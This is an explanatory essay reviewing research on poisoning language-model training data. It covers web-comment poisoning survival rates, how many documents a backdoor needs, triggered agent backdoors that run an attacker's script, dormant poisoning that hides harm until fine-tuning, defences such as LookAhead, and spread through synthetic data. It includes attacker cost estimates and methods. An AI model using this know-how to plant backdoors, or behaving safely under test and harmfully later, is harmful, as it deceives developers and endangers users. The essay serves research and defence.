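Until recently, an attacker who could only poison training data seemed unable to make a neural network completely useless without replacing most of the dataset. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) argue in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that this was partly because researchers had usually let the attacker insert poison only once. In federated learning, by contrast, researchers had studied attackers who could send false updates at every step, and those attackers could ruin a model.

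Bouaziz and colleagues studied a data poisoner who reads the model's weights at each training step and calculates a harmful update. The attacker then searches for images and labels that would produce a similar update if the model trained on them. Privacy researchers had developed this technique, called gradient inversion, to reconstruct people's private training data from the updates their devices send. The attacker cannot see the clean images in the current batch, but uses a separate collection of similar images as a guide.

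The search does not always succeed, because some harmful updates don't correspond to any possible image. Poisoned data were therefore less effective overall than false updates, but they did just as much damage in the worst case. With as little as 1% poisoned data, the attack reduced an image classifier to the accuracy of random guessing. Some attacks also worked against a defense that discards updates unlike the rest.

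In the earlier calculation, an attacker with a small share of the data could barely move an average because each point had to lie within a distance r of the centre. A neural network trains on the average of many gradients, and one carefully chosen image can produce a much larger gradient than an ordinary one, so a small share of the data can have a large share of the influence. A poison rate therefore doesn't measure an attacker's power unless the study also states how much each item can change the model.

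Bouaziz and colleagues describe their attacker as a worst case, and few outsiders could read a model's weights and add data at every step. Participants in federated learning come closest to having that access. People who plant text on web pages for a language model to learn from usually can't adjust the text after each model update.

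## How poison enters language model training data, and how much is enough

An attacker who plants text on the web for a language model to learn from has to leave it there and wait. Waiting can help the attacker, because a training corpus usually combines many crawls made over several years.

Suppose a prankster wants chatbots to believe that a fictional detective owned a ginger cat, and publishes ten pages about the cat each month for 25 months. Each new Common Crawl snapshot collects at most ten new pages about the cat among billions of others, so someone comparing it with the previous snapshot would notice nothing odd. A developer who pools all the snapshots may still collect all 250 pages. The prankster has to word the pages differently because developers remove duplicates, but doesn't need to know when anyone will crawl the web or train a model.

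### From a comment section to a training corpus

Early work on poisoning web data focused on sources an attacker could identify in advance. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could spend about $60 on expired domains and control 0.01% of some large datasets. They also described an attack on Wikipedia, which developers often download as a dated snapshot. Editors soon undo most vandalism, but a change made just before the snapshot can stay in the dataset permanently. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The attack must be timed to the snapshot, and it affects only one site.

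Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to a much wider range of sites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances that a planted comment gets through each step to estimate the chance that it reaches the final training data.

To avoid posting on real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had already collected in late 2025 and replaced existing comments with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. The last column of the table is the product of the values for each step.

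| Step | Share that gets through | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. These filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment passes depends largely on the article above it. The planted comments passed slightly less often than the originals, which passed 7.2% of the time. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase how often they passed.

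The paper gives the overall chance as 0.13% in its main analysis and 0.15% in its introduction. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) at the lower figure, or about 167,000 at the higher one.

In most of those attempts the attacker would post nothing, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, chance of surviving, so 250 surviving comments require about 6,300 posted ones. Over two years that is fewer than nine a day, spread across many sites.

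The real number could be higher, partly because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a breakdown of comment platforms, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of pages with comment features let people post without an account. They did not test spam filters or human moderators. Moderators have more time to remove a comment if the attacker posts it long before the next crawl. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. But an attacker could look for neglected sites whose articles are likely to pass the filters, instead of choosing pages at random.

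Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. But to reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, and each comment would be only a small part of its page.

HALFLIFE suggests that buying advertisements does not work as a way to poison training data, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of sites at once. Of more than a million advertising slots on pages from Common Crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later, and none contained a text advertisement. Loading 10,000 pages in a full browser filled most slots, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the crawler did not collect. About 5.6% of the advertising units contained text, but it was leaked program code or links generated by Google, none of it written by advertisers.

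Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages, plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived 70.0% of the time and the trigger 6.7%. Rewriting is therefore much more effective against backdoors with odd triggers than against false claims that look ordinary.

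### How many documents a backdoor needs

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, an attacker needs more poison for each new generation of models, because larger models train on more data.

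Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each received about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

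The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after an unusual trigger string. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down.

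The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the result changed little even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

"Near-constant" describes how the required number changed across those models and datasets. It doesn't mean that 250 documents can teach a model anything, or that the number will stay the same for models far larger than 13 billion weights. The number also depends on how the developer trains. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, they needed 20 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate sets how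 far each batch of data moves the weights.)

Combining the 250 documents with HALFLIFE's survival rate also has two problems. First, the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of pages, an attacker would need over 30 times as many comments, which would raise the 190,000 attempts to about 6 million. Second, the backdoor relied on random tokens, which rewriting almost always removes. The 190,000 is therefore the number of attempts needed to get 250 short comments into a corpus, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor.

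Graf and colleagues did train models on comment-style poison, and their results provide another test of whether the number of poisoned texts or their share of the data better predicts the effect. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and the poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. Larger models again received proportionally more data. At a fixed poison rate of 0.001%, the shift towards the favoured company grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, so share alone predicted the effect poorly.

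The amount of poison was a better guide to the shift in preferences. A 65-million-weight model with a poison rate of 0.01% and a 709-million-weight model with a rate of 0.001% both trained on 260,000 to 290,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. The match is not always so close. A 150-million-weight model that trained on 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16.0 points, while a 1.3-billion-weight model that trained on 520,000 shifted by 11.2. All these shifts were measured before fine-tuning, which weakened the effect, especially in the larger models.

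One likely reason a fixed amount of poison can work at different scales is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility, but their main runs can't separate the effects of model size and data because the two grew together. They also trained models on half or double the usual data, and the results provide some evidence that dilution by clean data matters little for this backdoor even when model size stays the same.

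### When the share matters

A study of models trained on DNA seems to contradict the idea of a fixed count. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained a small version of Evo 2 and a model from the GENERator family to continue DNA sequences as a language model continues text. In each poisoned stretch of DNA, or window, a short trigger sequence came just before a long artificial one, such as a single letter repeated about a thousand times.

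The researchers increased the amount of poisoned data during training and tested the models at intervals. No trigger had a detectable effect until poisoned windows made up about 0.35% of all the windows the model had seen. For the trigger that Evo 2 learned most easily, the attack's success rate rose from 2% at that point to 14% at 0.42%, and reached 100% by 0.69%.

This looks like a threshold in the share of poison, but the schedule also raised the count. For Evo 2, suppose the full run has T windows, of which N are poisoned, and let f be the fraction of the run completed so far. The schedule places Nf² poisoned windows among the first fT, so the share at that point is

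Nf² / (fT) = (N/T) × f.

When the share doubles, the model has therefore trained on four times as many poisoned windows and for twice as long. The experiment can't show which of these made the backdoor work.

The percentages also measure different things. Koilakos and colleagues counted a whole window as poisoned, although the trigger and the artificial sequence filled only about 1% of it in GENERator's data, so poisoning 0.35% of windows altered about 0.004% of the DNA. That is close to the dose in the other study's smallest language model, where 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens.

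The best evidence that the poisoned share of training data can matter is that one of GENERator's three triggers had no effect even at a dose of 2%, after about 27,000 poisoned examples. GENERator reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and the last block of this trigger was the third most common in the corpus, with about 31 million occurrences. For every poisoned example, that block appeared about 1,150 times in ordinary DNA, followed by something else, compared with about 220 and 250 times for the last blocks of the two triggers that worked. A similar version of the failed trigger worked in Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time.

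Koilakos and colleagues explain the failure as a competition between poisoned and ordinary examples, which suggests a way to reconcile count and share. Suppose a trigger occurs naturally at a rate r per token in a corpus of D tokens. It then has rD ordinary occurrences. If an attacker needs at least k poisoned examples for each ordinary one, the number required is

n = k × r × D.

When a trigger occurs naturally, n grows in proportion to the corpus, so the attacker needs to poison a constant share of it. An invented string has an r close to zero, so almost no clean text competes with the poisoned examples, and the attacker needs only enough of them for the model to learn the association, regardless of how much unrelated text the corpus contains. This would explain the near-constant count, but GENERator's single failure is not enough to estimate k or to establish that such a ratio exists for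 language models.

The same reasoning applies to false claims. A few hundred false pages about an obscure detective's cat may have no accurate pages to compete with, whereas a false claim about Sherlock Holmes would have to compete with many.

Share also matters more when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones trained in the same way, and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text. This relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

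Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C is a constant. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and how long it had trained.

A non-whole exponent needs explaining, because if a model's error changes smoothly as poison enters the data, a should normally be 2 for small doses, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues show that other exponents can arise in a simplified model whose data include rare but very large values. The model caps these values. A high cap preserves more useful information from unusual clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. With the best compromise between the two, the exponent depends on how much clean data the model has for each feature it must learn:

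- With only a few clean examples per feature, a = q/(q + 2).
- With plenty of clean examples per feature, a = 2 − 2/q.

Large values are rarer when q is higher. If q is 2, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so removing 99% of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. When clean data are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the feature it affects, and reducing the poisoned share mostly reduces the number of features affected. When clean data are plentiful, poison reaches every feature, but the clean data dilute it.

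A rare trigger resembles a feature with almost no clean examples, so the theory fits the explanation above. It doesn't prove that explanation, because it predicts general error rather than the success of a backdoor. Applying the theory to real language models also requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave for future work to establish. Their results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, since a model can learn a hidden response from a tiny share of its data while its performance on ordinary text barely changes.

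The amount of poison needed also depends on the attacker's goal, because some behaviours are harder to teach than others. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to train a command-line agent to run a script from an attacker's server. They used a model with 4 billion weights and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that a rare string called for the command to run the script. After training the model further on clean data, the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each test prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command.

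When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. It succeeded on 0.8% with 50,000 documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at 2,500 documents to chance, because they trained only one model at each of these two doses. Chance may also have exaggerated the drop from the highest dose. The three models trained at that dose averaged 10.5%, and this comparison uses the one with the highest success rate.

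Even 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, had very little effect on the finished agent. The later clean training, which the models that produced gibberish had not gone through, may explain part of the difference. The trigger's rarity can't be the only thing that matters, because at the same 0.1% dose a more ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts on average. The prompts with the file path asked for help setting up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step, while those with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks. A planted behaviour may be much easier to produce when it suits the request.

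### Slow and sudden poisoning

Developers commonly shuffle a corpus before training, so a page from 2023 may sit next to one from 2026. If the same documents survive crawling and filtering, the shuffled corpus will look much the same whether the attacker published them over three years or in one week. The main advantage of publishing slowly would then be that more of the poison survives, because moderators and filters are less likely to catch it.

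The main experiments on language models match this shuffled case. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data, and Hu and colleagues assume that poison enters at random positions.

Souly and colleagues varied the spacing and order of poisoned examples in smaller tests. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training, and added poison that taught it to switch from English to German. In some runs every batch of data contained poison, and in others only every second or fifth batch did. Poison made up between 10% and 50% of each poisoned batch. The total number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches. The researchers suggest that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned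 data, and dense packing gives it fewer updates for the same number of examples.

Concentrated poison was also tested at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. With the learning rate held constant, four fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate at each point. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples.

The position of the poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Spreading them evenly through the data worked best. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean data that followed removed the backdoor. At the end, about 100 poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but not if it fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

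These results suggest that poison delivered all at once is not necessarily more effective than poison spread out, at least in fine-tuning. Spacing could also matter in pretraining if a developer keeps updating a model on recent pages, or saves certain data for the last stage, as Apertus's developers did. In those cases, when an attacker publishes a page may affect when the model learns from it.

No published experiment appears to have pretrained a large language model with the same total dose of poison delivered gradually in one run and suddenly in another. The DNA study's software for Evo 2 allowed a similar comparison, since it could spread poison evenly or increase it over time, but the study's reported dose results use the increasing schedule. It is therefore unknown whether gradual poisoning has a stronger or weaker effect on a large model than sudden poisoning at the same dose.

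### Attempts outside the laboratory

People have already tried to influence chatbots by publishing large amounts of text. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that it might be aimed partly at language models. That year NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and some cited the network's pages.

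A citation is good evidence that a chatbot found a page through a web search while answering. It doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that page. If the developer did, blocking the site would not be enough.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. They argue that chatbots mostly cite these sites when asked about topics that few reliable sources have covered. Differences in the questions asked could therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies.

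A tester could look for an effect of training by asking the same questions with web search turned off. A model that repeated a claim might still have learned it from the Russian outlets that the network copies. Stronger evidence would be a model repeating a false detail that had appeared only on the network's own pages before the model's training data ended. The number of articles and the citations don't provide that evidence.

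Poison Fountain, a project The Register reported on in January 2026, openly tries to corrupt AI training data. Its anonymous organisers, who say they work in the AI industry, ask website owners to link to corrupted text so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Much of the text is code with subtle mistakes. The project shows that some people want to poison models, but counting participating sites or downloaded pages would not measure how much of the text passed the filters or changed a model.

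The finding about 250 documents offers little support for Poison Fountain. That experiment trained models to give one response to an unusual trigger. For faulty code without a trigger, the share of the corpus is likely to matter, because the model also learns from all the working code. Developers can also read about the project and block the addresses that supply the text. A patient attacker who kept the plan secret and posted nine comments a day would be harder to find.

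## Whether poison survives later training

An attacker who poisons a model in small doses gains from a new dose only if the earlier ones still have some effect. Between doses and before release, the developer trains the model on clean data, which the attacker has not altered. Persistence is the share of a poisoned behaviour that remains after this training. If poison raised a model's preference for one company by 10 percentage points and clean training reduced the shift to 4 points, persistence would be 40%.

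Suppose each dose adds the same effect s, and each round of clean training leaves a fraction p of whatever has built up. Just after the latest of many doses, the total effect is

s + ps + p²s + … = s/(1 − p).

If p is 0.4, the total never exceeds 1.67 times the effect of a single dose, however long the attack lasts. If p is 0.9, it can approach ten times. It grows without limit only if clean training removes nothing. Real training is less regular, but the calculation shows why a patient attacker needs poison that survives later training as well as getting past the filters.

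Clean training can weaken poison by dilution or by forgetting. Suppose a chatbot has learned from poisoned pages the false claim that a fictional detective owned a ginger cat. In dilution, the developer adds accurate pages about the detective, so the false ones become a smaller part of what the model learns about him. In forgetting, training on something else, such as polite conversation, happens to change the weights enough that the model stops mentioning the cat. Further training, perhaps on detective quizzes, may bring the false claim back. Because of this reactivation, a low persistence score may not be final.

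### A preference that fades and a backdoor that lasts

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether poison persists more in larger models. In the first, Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, then fine-tuned them using only clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows the results when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

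| Weights | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

A larger share of the shift survived fine-tuning at lower doses. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, the three smallest models kept 60% to 66% of the shift and the largest kept 21%. But the largest model's final shift was similar at every dose, at 2.3 points for the lowest dose, 3.3 for ten times that dose and 2.6 for a hundred times. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, these differences may be due to chance. Still, an attacker who spent years planting a hundred times as many comments would have gained almost nothing in that model after fine-tuning.

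The wording that looks most like an ordinary comment, without labels such as "Q" and "A", did worst in the larger models. It shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning and by −0.3 afterwards.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the command-line agents described earlier, which they had poisoned to run an attacker's script. Poison again made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The team first fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 clean examples, nearly half about command-line work. They then used preference training on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command, averaged over three models.

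| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
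| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Average scores rose with model size, but models of the same size varied widely. With the file path, the three finished 1.7-billion-weight agents scored between 24.4% and 83.5%. Counting any success in 32 tries also gives higher figures than counting single tries. On a single try, the 4-billion-weight agents produced the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string.

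Supervised fine-tuning probably made the backdoor look stronger by teaching the models the chat format used in the tests, which the base models could not yet follow. The first column therefore can't serve as a baseline for persistence, which it would put above 100%. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison and each fine-tuned model in a chat format, so the change of format may instead account for some of the apparent forgetting.

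### Does a rare trigger protect a backdoor?

One explanation for the conflict is that clean data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly correct the model's response to it. Fine-tuning is more likely to change a preference between two companies, because it affects how the model answers questions in general.

The backdoor's stability in later training fits this explanation. With the file path, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-weight agents changed by less than two points during preference training and reinforcement learning. On a standard set of clean command-line prompts, the finished agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples, so later training had almost no chance to correct the behavior.

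But Hu and colleagues also tried a second kind of poison with the same triggers, and it almost entirely failed. The first kind consisted of documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. The second consisted of imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. After all the clean training, the success rate with the file path in the largest model was 3.2% for the transcripts and 92.7% for the prose. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%. This suggests that a trigger's absence from clean data is not enough to preserve a backdoor.

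Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a fact from the prose that they could apply in any format, while from the transcripts they learned a pattern of reply that clean conversations overwrote. Alternatively, the models may never have learned a usable backdoor from the transcripts. The transcripts used 32 chat formats, none of which matched the finished agent's, and the scores after pretraining can't show whether the model later forgot the backdoor or never learned it.

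Other evidence also counts against the simple explanation. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean data removed a backdoor when all the poison came first, even though the backdoor had a trigger. The preference for Boeing also faded, although general fine-tuning sets probably contain few comparisons of Boeing with Airbus. Graf and colleagues do not report how many theirs contained.

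The variety of the poison may matter more. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At the highest dose, each text must have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training data, assuming about 50 tokens per text. Hu and colleagues generated documents from 10,000 topics and, for the prose version, 50 styles. A model trained on a claim in many settings may be more likely to apply it in a new one. The total amount of poison explains less, since it was about 52 million tokens for Graf and colleagues' largest model and 100 million for every model that Hu and colleagues trained at this dose.

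Larger models also learn more from each example, which could explain both patterns. They would learn more from clean fine-tuning when it is relevant to the poisoned behaviour, and remember the poison better when it isn't. Researchers could test this by putting both kinds of poison into the same model and varying how often the clean data mention the trigger or compare the companies. For now, the two studies show that persistence depends on what the poison teaches and how, and that model size alone does not reliably predict it.

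### Poison that appears after fine-tuning

Most of Hu and colleagues' base models rarely showed the backdoor, probably because they had not yet learned a chat format. An attacker can also hide harmful behavior deliberately through dormant poisoning, which alters a model so that it behaves safely at release but becomes harmful when a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The attacker has to control the model before release, so this risk comes from suppliers of open models rather than from people who post comments on the web.

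Gloaguen and colleagues' method, FAB, simulates the user's fine-tuning. At each step, the attacker makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it briefly on ordinary data. The attacker then adjusts the original weights to make the original behave safely and the trained copy behave harmfully. Adding random noise to the weights during this process makes the attack depend less on guessing the user's data correctly.

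Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended the method from chatbots to agents in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*. They hid three kinds of harmful behaviour in each model: cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. On test cases of these kinds, a poisoned Qwen3-4B agent took the harmful action 1.0% of the time at release and 98.7% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data. For Granite-4.2-8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 97.3%. On a benchmark they had not used for poisoning, the rates started higher, rising from 27% to 89% for Qwen and from 26% to 83% for Granite.

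Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a clean model's safety training too. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a clean Qwen3-4B chatbot on school mathematics, its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 9.5%. The poisoned version's rate rose from 0.0% to 61.5%, so the poison accounted for most of that increase.

A test at release measures the released weights, but the harm comes from weights that don't exist until a user fine-tunes the model, so more test prompts would not solve the problem. Testers could fine-tune trial copies on several harmless datasets and test those, which would probably expose an attack as strong as this one. But they can't try every dataset and training setting that users might choose, and an attacker who knew the trial datasets could try to make the model behave safely after fine-tuning on them.

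Poison can also escape a release test without any later training. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, made tiny changes to training images so that small disturbances would easily fool the resulting classifier. In one test, accuracy on clean images was 72% with or without the poison, but the poisoned classifier could be fooled by a disturbance about a third as large as the unpoisoned one required. The attack was less well hidden elsewhere, and on CIFAR-10 one classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

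### A defence against dormant poison

A dormant attacker has to make the released model behave safely, and Lee and colleagues use this in a defence called LookAhead. Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests and records how the released model responds to each. The model also writes a harmless version of each request. During fine-tuning, LookAhead previews each update and checks whether it would weaken the recorded behaviour.

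Let ℓ(θ) be the model's error in predicting its original safe response to a harmful request, and let h(θ) be its error in predicting that same response to the harmless version. If θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ′ for the previewed ones, the penalty for each example is

max(0, ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ₀)) + max(0, h(θ₀) − h(θ′)).

The first part is positive if the safe response has become less likely where it is appropriate. The second is positive if the same response, often a refusal, has become more likely where it is not. An update that causes neither change incurs no penalty.

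The table compares LookAhead with ordinary fine-tuning and four existing defences. All figures are percentages. The agent figures are averages over two benchmarks, and the last two columns are for the chatbot version of Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Harmful actions, Qwen3-4B agent | Harmful actions, Granite-4.2-8B agent | Harmful answers, chatbot | Harmless requests refused, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
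| Before fine-tuning | 14.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.9 | 90.2 | 61.5 | 0.8 |
| SafeDelta | 94.7 | 69.7 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Safety-mix | 8.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Lisa | 5.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| AsFT | 25.5 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 0.4 |
| LookAhead | 3.5 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

SafeDelta protected the chatbot but not the agents, so a result for one kind of system may not carry over to another. Safety-mix, which adds safety examples to the user's data, made the chatbot refuse 44% of harmless requests. Lisa came closest to LookAhead. It allowed fewer harmful actions than LookAhead on the Granite agent, but that agent's average score on ordinary tasks was 62.5%, compared with 75.9% under LookAhead. LookAhead's weakest result for agents was on a small model that works from screenshots, where it reduced harmful actions from 80.3% to 14.2%.

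Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned chatbot three times in a row, on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Without a defence, the rate of harmful answers was 61.5%, then 64.5%, then 73.0%, so further clean training did not weaken the poison's effect. With Lisa, the rate was 4.5%, 1.5% and 23.0%. An evaluator who stopped after two rounds would have thought that Lisa was still working. With LookAhead, the rate never exceeded 1.5%.

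The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about LookAhead. This is a serious gap, because FAB already simulates the user's fine-tuning, and an adaptive attacker could add LookAhead to that simulation and look for poison that survives it. The defence also protects only users who apply it, and a user has little reason to do so if the model passed every test at release.

### From one model to the next

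Poison could also outlast the original model. Developers often use one model's answers to train another, and some of a poisoned model's answers may carry the poison to the new model.

How much gets through depends on the questions. Let q be the share of questions that contain the trigger or concern the poisoned topic. Let a be the chance of a poisoned answer to one of those, and b the chance of a poisoned answer to any other question. The poisoned share of the synthetic data is then

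qa + (1 − q)b.

Ordinary poison affects only its own topic or trigger, so b is close to zero and the poisoned share can't be much higher than q. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.3 million questions from public training sets and found that q was at most 0.24% for the topics they studied. The attacker doesn't choose the second developer's questions, so adding more poison to the first model hardly helps.

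To test this, Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the standard attacks they tried worked well on that model, but little of the poison appeared in its answers to ordinary questions. The highest share in their main results was 1.1%, and all the others were below 0.5%.

Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack avoids the limit by raising b. It hides the planted statement in normal answers to unrelated questions, at points where many continuations would be plausible, and can add linking text to make it fit. The model learns to insert the statement into answers on many subjects. When they combined this method with five existing backdoor attacks, between 22% and 67% of the synthetic answers contained the planted text. They report that models trained on these answers showed the planted behaviour about as often as the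 first model had.

The attack often made the backdoor less reliable in the first model. In one case, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 56.6%, although using half of the poison in its usual form restored it. The attack also depended heavily on placement. A false mathematical fact appeared in 62.4% of the synthetic answers with the best placement but in only 0.2% when it always came at the start.

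A statement that turns up in 60% of answers to unrelated questions should also be easy to notice, since someone who read ten answers at random would almost certainly see it. The best-disguised version of the false fact appeared in 14.5% of answers, so a reader of ten would miss it about a fifth of the time. The danger is therefore greatest when nobody reads the synthetic data, or when the statement is too bland to look suspicious.

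For poison to spread over many generations, each model has to pass on at least as large a share as it received. The standard attacks fall far short of this, since 2% of the training data became 1.1% or less of the output, and usually much less. The Virus Infection Attack increased the share more than tenfold in the backdoor tests. Liang and colleagues examine further generations only in a supplementary experiment, and their main results cover one handover. A third model would receive answers that already have the planted text in unrelated places, so further spread is plausible, but a developer who filtered or rewrote the answers at any stage could interrupt it. (Subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that show no sign of it, is a separate route.)

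### Which kinds of accumulation researchers have shown

The strongest evidence is for drift over repeated updates, but it comes from the network detectors, image classifiers and water plant detectors described earlier, all much simpler than a large language model. In many of those tests, the attacker supplied a large share of the new data or could read the model's weights. None of the language-model studies described here alternated poisoning with rounds of clean training, so they don't show whether small effects on the weights would add up.

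A planted page can affect a new model even if later training removed its effect from an old one. A developer who trains from scratch discards the old weights but may well reuse the old crawls. The HALFLIFE estimates make a slow build-up of planted pages in those crawls plausible. Whether the pages would still matter after fine-tuning depends on what the model learns from them, as the contrast between the faded preference and the lasting backdoor shows.

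The main evidence that traits pass between models covers a single transfer from one model to another, and that transfer required poison designed for it. An attacker who combined this route with poisoning through web crawls might not need many transfers, because synthetic answers that a developer publishes can end up in the next crawl. There they count as new documents and no longer depend on the model that wrote them.

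## What filters, monitoring and audits can and cannot detect

A developer can look for poison in the data before training, in changes between model versions, and in the finished model. Each check has to find something rare, and attackers who know how the check works can try to evade it.

### Filtering a large collection of documents

In a hypothetical example, a developer has collected 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and uses a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. The filter flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned.

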